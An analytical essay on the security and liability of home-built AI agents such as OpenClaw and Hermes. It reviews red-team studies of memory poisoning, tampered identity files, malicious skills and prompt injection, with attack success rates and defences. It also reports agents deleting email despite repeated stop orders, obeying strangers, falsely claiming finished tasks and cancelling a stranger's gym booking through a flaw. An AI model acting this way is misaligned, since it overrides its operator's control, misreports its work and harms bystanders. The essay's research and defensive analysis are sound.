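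Passwords and access keys are another weak point. According to OpenClaw's documentation from September 2026, the secret store keeps them unencrypted in a database file that only the owner's account on the computer can open. Other people who use the machine can't read the file, but programs running under the owner's account can, and by default these include the agent's own shell commands. Encryption would help if a thief copied the file, but the gateway would still need the key to unlock it, and that key would probably be on the same machine.

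OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes a better protection that already exists but is also off by default. A program gives the agent's commands a meaningless placeholder instead of an access key, and swaps in the real key only when a command sends the placeholder to the exact address the owner has approved for that key. If an agent is tricked into sending the placeholder to a thief, the thief does not get the key.

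OpenClaw has fixed reported flaws quickly but has been slow to change permissive defaults, roughly as the signalling theory predicts. A reported flaw has a number, a discoverer and a date, and leaving it open is embarrassing. OpenClaw regards its defaults as deliberate, so maintainers can close a complaint about them as invalid. The project needs some such policy, because an agent built to run commands can't treat every command as a breach. But the policy also means that a count of open flaws leaves out some of the largest risks.

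Steinberger's answer to the paper *Agents of Chaos* has the same problem. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, and he objected that they had presented agents with disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandbox as the default setup. The researchers did switch off some protections, and they shared agents meant for one person, but the shell access and the missing sandbox are OpenClaw's defaults.

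Users could punish a project for unsafe defaults by leaving, and OpenClaw has lost some of its following. TechSpot reports that Reddit threads now regularly send newcomers to Hermes Agent. But the complaints through July were mainly about stability, with users finding that the gateway failed to start after an update. Operators notice that kind of failure the same morning, while an unencrypted password file causes them no trouble until somebody steals it.

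### People with no name to lose

All of this applies to developers the public can identify. An operator usually has no audience. When an agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, Willison could trace it only to a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, so his readers had nobody to hold responsible.

People who use a pseudonym can still have a reputation to lose. Shadow, the maintainer who warned beginners away from OpenClaw, has standing under that name and would lose it by doing something reckless. How much this deters someone depends on how hard it would be to start again under another name. Somebody with a new account can easily abandon it and open another, so the threat of disgrace has almost no force.

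Forks raise a similar problem. A fork is a separate copy of a project's code that its owner can change. OpenClaw had 47,700 of them on GitHub by 2 March 2026. Most are probably harmless, since programmers routinely make a fork to propose a change. But some owners may remove a safety check and share the result. If such a fork attracts many users, its author gains a reputation and some reason to protect it, which won't happen if only twenty people use the fork for fraud.

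Operators have one strong reason to be careful because they suffer many of the accidents themselves, such as losing ten years of photographs. This self-interest doesn't depend on laws or reputation, and it can be stronger than a firm's concern for any single customer. But it fails when the operator doesn't understand the risk, and it doesn't protect the other people an agent can harm.

### Harm larger than the injurer's assets

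Legal liability is supposed to fill that gap by making people pay for the harm they do to others, but it works poorly on people who can't pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when someone causes more harm than their assets and insurance can cover. Such a person has too little reason to take care, because they can't lose more than they have.

Take an operator with $20,000 and no insurance whose agent could do $1 million of damage to others. In the worst case the operator loses $20,000, so the threat of a lawsuit makes them weigh only 2 percent of the harm. Now suppose that a precaution costing $500 would reduce the chance of this accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. It prevents $8,000 of harm on average, sixteen times what it costs. The operator's own benefit depends on how much they have to lose:

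| Operator's assets | Average saving to the operator | Does a $500 precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $160 | No |
| $62,500 | $500 | Just breaks even |
| $1,000,000 | $8,000 | Yes |

The middle row shows that an operator can have far less than $1 million and still find the precaution worthwhile, so the problem should not be exaggerated. If the precaution cost only $100, even the operator with $20,000 would take it. Liability fails mainly when precautions are burdensome, and for an agent most of the burden is inconvenience. Approving commands costs no money, but an operator who bought a computer so that the agent could work overnight may value the lost convenience at well over $160.

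Shavell points out that firms can be judgment-proof too. A company with $50 billion has a strong incentive to avoid a $1 million harm, because it would have to pay for all of it. But if it caused a $5 trillion disaster, it could lose only its $50 billion, so it would weigh 1 percent of the harm, a smaller share than the operator in the example. The difference between firms' and hobbyists' incentives under liability is therefore clearest for harms of moderate size, since neither could pay more than a small part of the damages from a catastrophe.

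An operator can also escape liability because nobody identifies them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that economists had wrongly treated this "disappearing defendant" as the same thing as one who can't pay. Together, the two problems weaken deterrence further. If the operator with $20,000 has only a one in ten chance of being identified, they take just 0.2 percent of the harm into account. But the two problems need different remedies. Courts could in principle make up for a one in ten chance of catching a rich offender by awarding ten times the damages, but that would have no effect on somebody who is already bankrupt.

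Governments often require minimum assets or liability insurance because some people can't pay for the harm they cause, as they do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such rules can improve people's decisions but may also exclude those with little money, even when their activity is worthwhile. Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is, and otherwise it makes carelessness cheaper.

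An insurer could ask an OpenClaw operator for the results of the software's built-in security check and charge less if the sandbox were on, but the operator could turn it off the next day. Proof of insurance also can't be checked at download, because anyone can download the program without giving a name. A state could more easily put the requirement on model companies, which already have their customers' payment details.

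Criminal law avoids part of the problem, since a person with no money can still go to prison. But it suits deliberate fraud or hacking much better than an honest mistake with an agent's settings, and the police still have to find the offender.

### Publishing code and running it

The law treats the person who publishes an agent framework differently from the person who runs it. Under the MIT licence, developers supply their software "as is", without warranty, and disclaim liability for damage. Courts may not enforce this disclaimer fully, especially after gross negligence or where consumer law forbids it. It also doesn't bind people who never accepted the licence, such as a stranger whom the agent defames. But a stranger who sues the developer has to address the operator's role in the harm, because the operator chose the agent's accounts, permissions and goal.

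Steinberger gave too much regulation in Europe as a reason for moving to the United States in 2026. The European Union's three most relevant laws are fairly gentle with people who publish free software without making a business of it:

| EU law | Unpaid publisher of a free framework | Business that sells an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Mostly exempt, except for high-risk systems, banned uses and transparency duties | Duties depend on the system's risk and the firm's role |
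| Cyber Resilience Act | Outside the law, or subject to light duties as a "steward" | Must build in security and fix flaws |
| Product Liability Directive | Exempt | Liable for defects even without negligence |

Under the AI Act, the provider of a system that deals directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies even if the system is published under a free licence, and it may well cover an agent that answers a text message from its user's brother. Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the Act's duties for users.

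The Cyber Resilience Act created a category called "steward" for organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation appears to be one, and describes its role with the same word. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators, but regulators can't fine it for breaking the Act. Financial support from companies does not by itself make a free project commercial. Nous Research would find it harder to claim an exemption because it is a business. Most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027.

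The Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets consumers claim for destroyed personal data as well as for injury. A breach of privacy alone is not enough, so a consumer may be able to claim for an inbox that an agent deletes but not for one that it leaks. If a company builds free code into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that code and the volunteers who wrote it are not. Microsoft would therefore be liable for defects in the OpenClaw code in any version of Scout it sells in Europe. This is a sensible answer to Shavell's problem because it puts liability on a party that can pay. When an operator builds an agent at home from volunteers' code, there is no seller to take on that liability.

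The new American laws on frontier AI barely affect developers of agent frameworks. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also targets developers of the largest models. Framework developers write code that runs an existing model in a loop, which involves no training. A law against publishing that code would also face constitutional objections, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

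Operators get much less protection. Ordinary law on negligence, fraud and computer intrusion applies to them whether they act by hand or through an agent, though prosecutors may have trouble proving intent when the agent chose the method. Blaming the software is unlikely to work as a general defence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The law is strictest with operators, but they often have the least money and are the hardest to identify.

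### Employers, Chinese authorities and code hosts

Employers have more power over many operators than courts do. Someone with $20,000 in savings may earn several times that in a year, and an employer can fire them without a trial. Employers also control the machines and accounts that an agent would use at work.

They have good reason to use that control. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, puts these agents in a familiar category, accounts with unusually wide powers. Krebs on Security wrote in March that the agents blur the line between a trusted colleague and an insider threat. Fortune (2026) reported that Ben Seri, of the security firm Zafran, saw little chance of suppressing people's curiosity about OpenClaw but expected large companies to adopt it slowly.

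A workplace ban on agents protects the employer's systems but doesn't cover employees' own computers. If an employee connects an agent at home to a work email account, the company may find out only after something goes wrong. Strict rules can encourage employees to do this, which is one argument for offering staff an approved agent such as Scout.

In March 2026 China's government, like a cautious employer, moved to stop state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from using OpenClaw because it could leak or delete data and because of the energy it consumed. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around the same software, and Tencent and Z.ai offered services based on it. The two policies are partly compatible, because the central government kept the agent away from the records it most wanted to protect, while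 local officials saw a chance of new business. Both policies did little to restrict private individuals using the software on their own laptops.

The companies and projects that host code can act against people whom no employer or ministry controls. GitHub can remove a malicious fork or close its owner's account, and ClawHub's moderators can take down a skill. Known authors, who lose followers and download counts built up over months, have more to lose than anonymous ones, whose accounts took a few minutes to create. Removal is still worthwhile because a dangerous skill does most of its damage where other people can easily find it, though removal doesn't delete the copies they have already installed.

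## How far a model's safety training protects a home-built agent

An anonymous operator with no savings has little reason to fear a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. But the operator's agent usually runs on a model that a company trained to refuse some requests and to ask before taking drastic steps. That training could limit what such an operator can do with the agent, and it could also protect careful operators from accidents and attackers.

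Safety training might also fail to carry over from chatbots to agents. A chatbot that makes a mistake produces bad text, whereas an agent also works with tools, old memories and instructions written by strangers. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found safety training for chat does not reliably transfer to agents. Several groups have since tested this in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

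### Twelve harms on a live agent

For *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang and colleagues set up OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with a working Gmail account, local files and the payment service Stripe, in test mode so that no money moved. They chose twelve harmful actions. Six leaked private information, such as customer records, a passport scan or notes from a psychiatric evaluation. The other six were hard to reverse, such as refunding customers, ending a contract by email or permanently deleting messages.

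The researchers tested each model on 88 cases, running each case five times. In 12 cases, they simply made a request that could lead to harm. In the other 76, they first tampered with the agent's persistent state (its memory, identity files and skills). They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and they checked the outcome independently, for instance by seeing whether an email had arrived.

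| Model | No tampering | False memory | Altered identity files | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |

The first column is based on only 60 runs per model. Opus 4.6 took the harmful action in 6 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22, a large difference, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 differed by only one run.

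Tampering worked by making a harmful request look normal. An agent that would have asked before issuing a batch of refunds no longer asked once its memory described such refunds as routine. The researchers planted the false memories by messaging the agent over Telegram, as an owner would. The percentages therefore describe what happens once an attacker can send such messages, and don't measure how hard it is to gain that access.

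### A structural weakness that some models resist

Wang and colleagues call the weakness structural. Every model did much worse after every kind of tampering, and even the safest, Opus 4.6, went from 10.0 percent to at least 33.1 percent. An agent that learns has to be able to change its own files, and whoever can influence those changes can influence what the agent does later. On this reading, a better model would reduce the problem but not remove it.

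The same table also shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. Averaged over the three kinds of tampering, attacks succeeded 88 percent of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 44 percent with Opus 4.6. An operator could get that improvement by changing one setting, while keeping the same version of OpenClaw and the same permissions. Opus 4.6 with altered identity files was about as safe as Gemini 3.1 Pro with no tampering.

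Both readings are right, but about different attacks. A malicious skill can carry its harmful instructions in its description or in its program. The results for the two were far apart:

| Model | Harmful instructions in the skill's text | Harmful code in the skill's program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100% |

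Opus 4.6 almost never followed the planted text, but it ran the harmful program every time without reading the code first, so its caution didn't help. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the program first and refused to run it, so companies could presumably train models to do this more often. A sandbox would limit the damage whichever model the operator chose.

False memories fall in between. Opus 4.6 refused a quarter of the attempts to write one into its long-term memory file. When the researchers put the false memory there themselves, the model acted on it in 80 percent of runs, compared with 40 percent when they placed misleading context in the current conversation. An agent apparently gives less scrutiny to its stored memories than to what a person has just told it.

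Safety training can't be credited with the whole gap between models. Opus 4.6 is also more capable than Sonnet 4.5, and noticing that an instruction is out of place takes general ability. Across the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested, security and usefulness had a correlation of 0.94, although the security score gives some credit for usefulness, which exaggerates the link. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to test the same model in OpenClaw with and without its safety training. The distinction matters little to hobbyists in practice, since the model company supplies both the ability and the caution.

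### What an operator can add

Wang and colleagues then tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model that had done worst after tampering. All three were text for the agent to read. The first added facts to its memory, for example that refunds are irreversible. The second added rules to AGENTS.md. The third was a skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist for the agent to go through before any action with serious consequences. It covers whether the owner clearly asked for the action and whether anyone could undo it.

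| Defence on Sonnet 4.5 | No tampering | False memory | Altered identity files | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Rules in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist skill | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist worked best of the three, but malicious skills still succeeded 63.8 percent of the time. Programs account for most of the remaining successes. Of the 26 malicious skill cases, 14 hid the harm in a program, and if all 14 still worked, they alone would produce a success rate of 54 percent.

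Against the other two kinds of tampering, Sonnet 4.5 with the checklist was safer than Opus 4.6 without it. False memories succeeded 17.5 percent of the time against Sonnet and 44.2 percent against Opus, while altered identity files succeeded 9.2 percent and 33.1 percent of the time. This helps hobbyists, because anyone can write a checklist and share it for free. But its protection depends on how well the model follows it. The experiment also measured only harmful actions, so it doesn't show how often the checklist would interrupt ordinary work.

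The agent also had to load the checklist at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent did not open it on its own, even before sensitive operations, and attacks using false memories succeeded 71.7 percent of the time. An operator who installs a security skill and assumes it is working may be barely safer than before. A framework developer could solve this by loading such a skill by default.

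The researchers also tried to protect the agent's memory and identity files by instructing it to show its owner any change that could affect its future behaviour, and to wait for approval. Averaged over the four models, the share of malicious changes that the agents accepted fell from 87.0 to 5.0 percent, but the share of legitimate changes they accepted also fell, from 100 to about 6 percent. The models had become cautious about all such changes and could not tell an attack from an owner mentioning a new preference.

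Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an agent's ability to learn and its safety. The trade-off may be milder in daily use, because a real owner could answer the question and approve the change. The owner would then face one more approval prompt, though OpenClaw's developers have found that people soon stop reading those.

Ready-made security add-ons did less in a different test. Li and colleagues installed three free ones in OpenClaw and ran each with five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two of the add-ons typically raised a model's overall score by 2 to 8 points out of 100, and the third made almost no difference. Some models scored lower with an add-on than without one. The highest score with an add-on was 64.1, well below the 83.9 that Opus 4.6 scored with no protection. Sonnet 4.5 may be better than these models at following a safety checklist, but this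 is a guess, because the two studies used different attacks and add-ons.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

Both of these studies gave agents fixed sets of tasks, while *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, let people improvise. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers tried impersonation, social pressure and planted instructions on their six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access, and talked to people on the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

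The agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In several cases they reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Ash, one of the Kimi agents, agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner. She then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, and eventually offered to reset the whole email set-up, which it called the "nuclear" option. She confirmed when asked, and Ash cut off its own access to the mailbox.

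The model had done roughly what its makers would want by checking before a drastic step, but it checked with the stranger instead of its owner, who also owned the mailbox. The scoring rules in *Your Agent, Their Asset* would have counted stopping to ask as a successful defence.

The agents also resisted some attacks. Of the sixteen cases in the study's timeline, eight are classed as harmful and four as defensive, and the other four are about how the agents behaved as a community. The agents acted less independently than their permissions allowed, usually asking their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. It took several days to get one agent to check email and reply where appropriate, because at first it kept answering messages it had already answered.

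A study like this can prove that a failure is possible, since one example is enough, but it can't show how common the failure is. Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate rates, and the eight harmful cases could have come from twenty attempts or two thousand. The study also had no control group of matching agents under OpenClaw's recommended settings, so a reader can't tell how much the model, the framework and the laboratory's own choices each contributed to the failures. The cases don't allow a fair comparison of Kimi with Claude either, because the two sets of agents were on different servers.

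OpenClaw's builders objected to the study's set-up. *The Premise*, an unofficial web page supporting them, quotes a maintainer, Vignesh, who thought it "pretty disingenuous" to configure software "in all ways it isn't meant to be" and then claim to have tested it. The page also criticizes the study for not comparing OpenClaw with a similar product, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

The second complaint is fair. The first is also fair, within limits, and the researchers concede most of it. OpenClaw's documentation advises owners not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels, and the researchers deliberately gave such access. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a careful person whose agent takes orders from nobody else, and better evidence about operators who ignore the documentation. Steinberger has complained that there are many such operators. The researchers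 were more careful than a typical home user in one respect, because they kept the agents off personal computers.

### More models, and two frameworks compared

In a broader test published in June 2026, Li and colleagues ran twelve models in OpenClaw against several kinds of attack. On average across the models, planted instructions in emails, web pages and similar material caused an unsafe outcome 9 percent of the time. The rate was 42 percent for contaminated memory, 51 percent for attacks spread over several sessions and 62 percent for skills that hid their harmful code in a program. Models seem to have become fairly good at resisting the best-known attack but are much worse at resisting the others.

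Models that could otherwise resist attacks again failed when the malicious part of a skill was hidden in a program. Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.4 out of 100 when that part was in plain view and 31.6 when it was hidden.

Overall, Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of unsafe outcomes, at 12.9 percent, and GLM-4.7-Flash had the highest, at 61.7 percent. In tasks that involved no attacker, only a vague or risky request from a well-meaning user, Opus 4.6 caused harm 20 percent of the time and GLM-4.7-Flash 62 percent.

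The study also tested what happens when a user openly gives the agent malicious instructions, as someone undeterred by liability or reputation might. GPT-5.4 produced an unsafe outcome in 21.7 percent of these tasks, Opus 4.6 in 28.3 percent and GLM-4.7-Flash in 50 percent. The researchers then had another model repeatedly rewrite the requests in response to what the agent did. The rate rose to 39.1 percent for GPT-5.4 but fell to 19.6 percent for Opus 4.6, perhaps because the more elaborate requests looked more suspicious. Safety training therefore stops much of what a hostile user asks for, but someone who keeps trying will often succeed.

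A language model graded all of these results, and that model was Opus 4.6, which also came first. Li and colleagues chose it because its judgements had matched people's best in a small trial, but it may still have been lenient with itself. Wang and colleagues, who relied on external evidence, also found Opus 4.6 the safest of their four, which makes the ranking more believable. The size of its lead is another matter. Both groups tested what three of the same models did in OpenClaw with a false or malicious memory already in place:

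| Model | Harmful outcomes, Wang and colleagues | Harmful outcomes, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 3.8% |

The same model in the same framework looks nearly immune in one study and highly vulnerable in the other. Wang and colleagues wrote their false memories by hand to be plausible for that agent, which probably made them harder to resist. A failure rate from a single study therefore reflects the attacks as much as the model, and comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

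Li and colleagues also ran eight open-weight models in OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and the smaller NanoClaw. The average scores were almost identical, at 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3 out of 100, but individual models varied much more. GLM-5 scored 62.3 in OpenClaw and 71.7 in Hermes, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 59.0 to 43.8. Part of DeepSeek's drop came from Hermes's stricter tool rules, which left more of its tasks unfinished, so a lower score did not always mean more harm. No framework was the safest for every model, so an operator who switches frameworks can't assume that a model's old results still apply.

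Hermes seems to have a particular weakness in its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found Hermes substantially more vulnerable than OpenClaw to attacks that plant false memories. Hermes is more permissive about what it saves, and it automatically carries every saved memory into later sessions.

A better model gives a home-built agent some protection. In *MemPoison* (2026), an attacker who could only chat with the agent Hermes succeeded every time when Hermes ran on Qwen3-Max, but the attack was noticeably weaker when Hermes ran on Opus 4.6. The paper suggests that safety training helps more when a model is deciding what to save than when it is answering from what it has already saved.

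The skills that Hermes writes for itself can also spread a problem without further action by an attacker. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a case where the agent's automatic review of its past work saved six items for reuse, five of them unsafe. In a new session, the agent used the unsafe skills in all three of its harmless tasks. It completed each task but also did harm, so an owner who checked only whether the tasks were done would have been satisfied.

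### Everyday work without an attacker

Most operators will spend far more time on ordinary errands than under attack. On 24 November, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that agents running on the best models fail about four in ten everyday tasks. The figure comes from ShellBench, a set of 100 tasks that the OpenClaw Foundation developed with several partners.

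The news report differs from its source in two places. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) lists twelve models, which fits the total of 53,100 runs, but the report mentions 13. GPT-6 Astra solved 75.1 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8 percent on all three, which the report wrongly describes as a fall in accuracy from 75 to 49 percent when the test was repeated. The model's success rate on a single attempt was 62.5 percent.

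The December version of *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. In a typical task, the agent gets a short request, such as choosing a restaurant for a group, and about 190 files to search, some of them out of date. Most tasks include checks for safety as well as correctness. An agent might fail a safety check by recommending that its owner pay an invoice twice, or by including login details in files meant for other people.

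Agents failed at least one safety check in 17.1 percent of attempts. Even when they got everything else right, they failed one 11.2 percent of the time. The rate depended heavily on the model, from 9.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 26.1 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash. It hardly depended on the framework:

| Framework | Attempts that failed a safety check |
|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 16.1% |
| Hermes Agent | 16.8% |
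| OpenClaw | 17.0% |
| Pi | 17.4% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 18.1% |

The choice of model changed the rate by almost 17 points, and the choice of framework changed it by 2. On these tasks, a company's own agent software was no safer than what hobbyists give away. This strongly supports the view that companies affect home-built agents mainly through the models they release. The evidence about products is weaker, because automated tests on this scale leave out the person who would normally answer a confirmation request.

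An agent that fails a safety check has not necessarily caused harm. In one task, 76 percent of attempts failed because the plan did not properly allow for collecting a child from school, and an agent could fail that check just by not mentioning the pickup. GPT-6.1 Sol graded most of the tasks, and the four models with the fewest safety failures all came from its maker, OpenAI. Human reviewers checked a sample of the grader's decisions and agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures in the sample. The true failure rates could be quite different, but only a very large error would make the rates for different models as similar as those for different frameworks.

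Price gives operators a reason to choose a less careful model. In OpenClaw, Koc and colleagues estimate that a task cost about 33 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol, which failed a safety check in 10.0 percent of attempts, and less than 3 cents with GLM-5.3 Flash, which failed in 27.9 percent. An agent that did 48 such tasks a day would cost about $16 a day with Sol and $1.30 with Flash. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.94 per task but failed only slightly less often than Sol, in 9.8 percent of attempts.

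## The recorded harm, and who bore it

An agent that fails a check in ShellBench doesn't lose anyone's real email or pay a real invoice twice. Real incidents are harder to study because they become public only when an operator or a victim chooses to describe them, and most of the famous ones rest on one person's account. Still, they show that a home-built agent's mistakes can harm either the operator who set its permissions or a person who had never heard of the software.

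### Losses to the operator

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, gave OpenClaw access to her real inbox after it had worked well on a small practice one. Willison quotes her telling it to suggest what it would archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals, while it kept running commands. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her Mac Mini and killed every process there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

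Yue blamed compaction, in which the framework shortens older text to fit the model's context. Her real inbox, unlike the smaller practice one, was big enough to trigger compaction, which removed her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, so she had taken more care than many operators would.

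The agent could delete mail all along, and the only restriction was an instruction in its context. If Yue had connected it through a login that could read messages but not delete them, the mail service would have refused the deletions regardless of what was in the model's context. The agent later wrote that it had broken her rule and added, "It won't happen again". But a model keeps nothing between calls, so that promise could affect its later behavior only if the agent saved it to a file that it reloads.

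There is little reason to doubt that this happened, since Yue published screenshots and the story embarrassed her professionally. The size of the loss is less certain. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in an international incident monitor, puts it at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists an agent that "reportedly tried to delete" them.

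Many smaller complaints never reached the news. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected some from Reddit in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*. One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and reported that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. At Anthropic's starting prices for Mythos 5.2, that many tokens would cost between $16 and $80. That bill would have been manageable, but Etzioni's 2023 warning about large bills still applies.

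Operators can also be harmed when the agent does nothing wrong. If an operator exposes OpenClaw's control panel to the internet, an outsider who gets in may be able to read the stored keys and conversations, or give the agent orders. A Reddit user claimed that more than 900 exposed gateways were leaking keys and chats. Security firms' scans confirm that many instances are exposed, but don't show whether anyone has already stolen data from them.

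An operator who installs a malicious skill to give an agent a new ability also installs a criminal's program. By default, OpenClaw lets such a program read the operator's files, and in experiments even a cautious model ran one. Another Reddit user described an add-on that "real devs installed" and that secretly copied their Amazon cloud credentials and the keys they used to log in to other machines. An anonymous post is weak evidence for any particular theft. Nobody has a good count of the victims, who may not notice that a key has been copied until somebody uses the copy.

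### Moltbook's open database

Operators who had their agents join and post on Moltbook, the social network for agents, took on a risk unrelated to their own settings. The site's database exposed private messages and credentials, a flaw that the security firm Wiz made public. The site went offline on 1 February 2026 and made every agent prove its identity again when it returned two days later. The flaw is well established, but exposure does not prove theft, and operators could not easily find out whether anyone had read their agents' exposed keys.

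The same weaknesses make it hard to learn anything about agents from what they supposedly wrote on Moltbook. Anyone with an access key could post as any registered agent, and one person could control hundreds of accounts. Some viral posts about machine consciousness came from human marketing accounts, and others had never appeared on the site. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a "huge amount of clearly human activity" on the site. An early Tsinghua University study estimated that 54 percent of activity came from people posing as bots, though it is unclear whether this includes people who told a real agent what to post.

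If about half the activity on the site was human, the alarming posts are weak evidence of what agents do when left alone, though Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". The leaked credentials would have been a problem even if people had written every post.

### Dating profiles on MoltMatch

Moltbook's popularity led programmers to build a dating site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf. The company Nectar AI then made its own version. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes two people who appeared on it without choosing to.

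Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his new OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms to see what it could do. The agent created a MoltMatch profile for him and began screening dates. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am". His instruction was broad enough to cover a dating site, and the agent needed no further approval to open an account in his name. These details come from Luo himself, and the harm to him was slight. Anyone who matched with the profile would also have read a description he had never checked.

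June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. AFP found her photographs on the profile of "June Wu", the third "most wanted" on the site, with nine matches. She told the agency she felt "very vulnerable" and wanted the profile taken down. The misuse of her pictures is well supported, but it is much less clear who was responsible. Agents on the site could only swipe, match, message and tip. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that already used her photographs.

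If Chun is right, a person, not an agent, decided to steal Chong's pictures, as people have done on dating sites for years, and the agent did the flirting. Nobody has published what the agent's operator asked it to do. Chong's case therefore shows that an agent's activity can harm a stranger, but it is poor evidence that agents misbehave on their own.

### A stranger on a gym's waiting list

Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry in Melbourne, used OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 to handle his email and calendar and book restaurants. In April 2026 he asked it to get him into a pilates class that was often overbooked. Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, reports that the agent found a way to book classes months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed.

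Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the head of the list, then told Bird, "it actually went through. So you've moved from #4 to #3 already". Bird asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't. He then had it write a security report and alert the gym's owners.

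Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) rightly calls the booking request "innocuous". The request about the waiting list was less innocuous, because Bird could move up only if somebody else moved down. A considerate assistant would have replied that there was no fair way to do it. Still, Bird had only asked whether it was possible, and the agent tried it on a real person.

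This was possible because the agent could send requests to the gym's system without Bird approving each one, and because the system accepted a cancellation from the wrong customer. OpenClaw's command approvals might have given Bird a chance to intervene, but only if he could tell from a line of code whose reservation it would cancel. Switching models might not have helped much either, since Opus 4.6 ranked safest in both studies that compared models in OpenClaw.

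The story comes almost entirely from Bird. He described it in a blog post, spoke to ABC News in Australia, and later deleted the post without explaining why. He declined an interview with the BBC. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software responded to requests for comment. ASD (2026), an Australian intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, published a notice about the risks but relied on ABC's report for the facts. Widespread coverage has made the case look better confirmed than it is. Bird's account is technically plausible, and missing checks of this kind are a common fault in web software.

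The security writer Bruce Schneier generalizes from this case in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). He expects AI to find and exploit any vulnerability a system has. The gym's flaw was harmless only while no customer looked for it. An agent may look for one simply because its operator wants a place in a class, and the person who loses that place may never learn why.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

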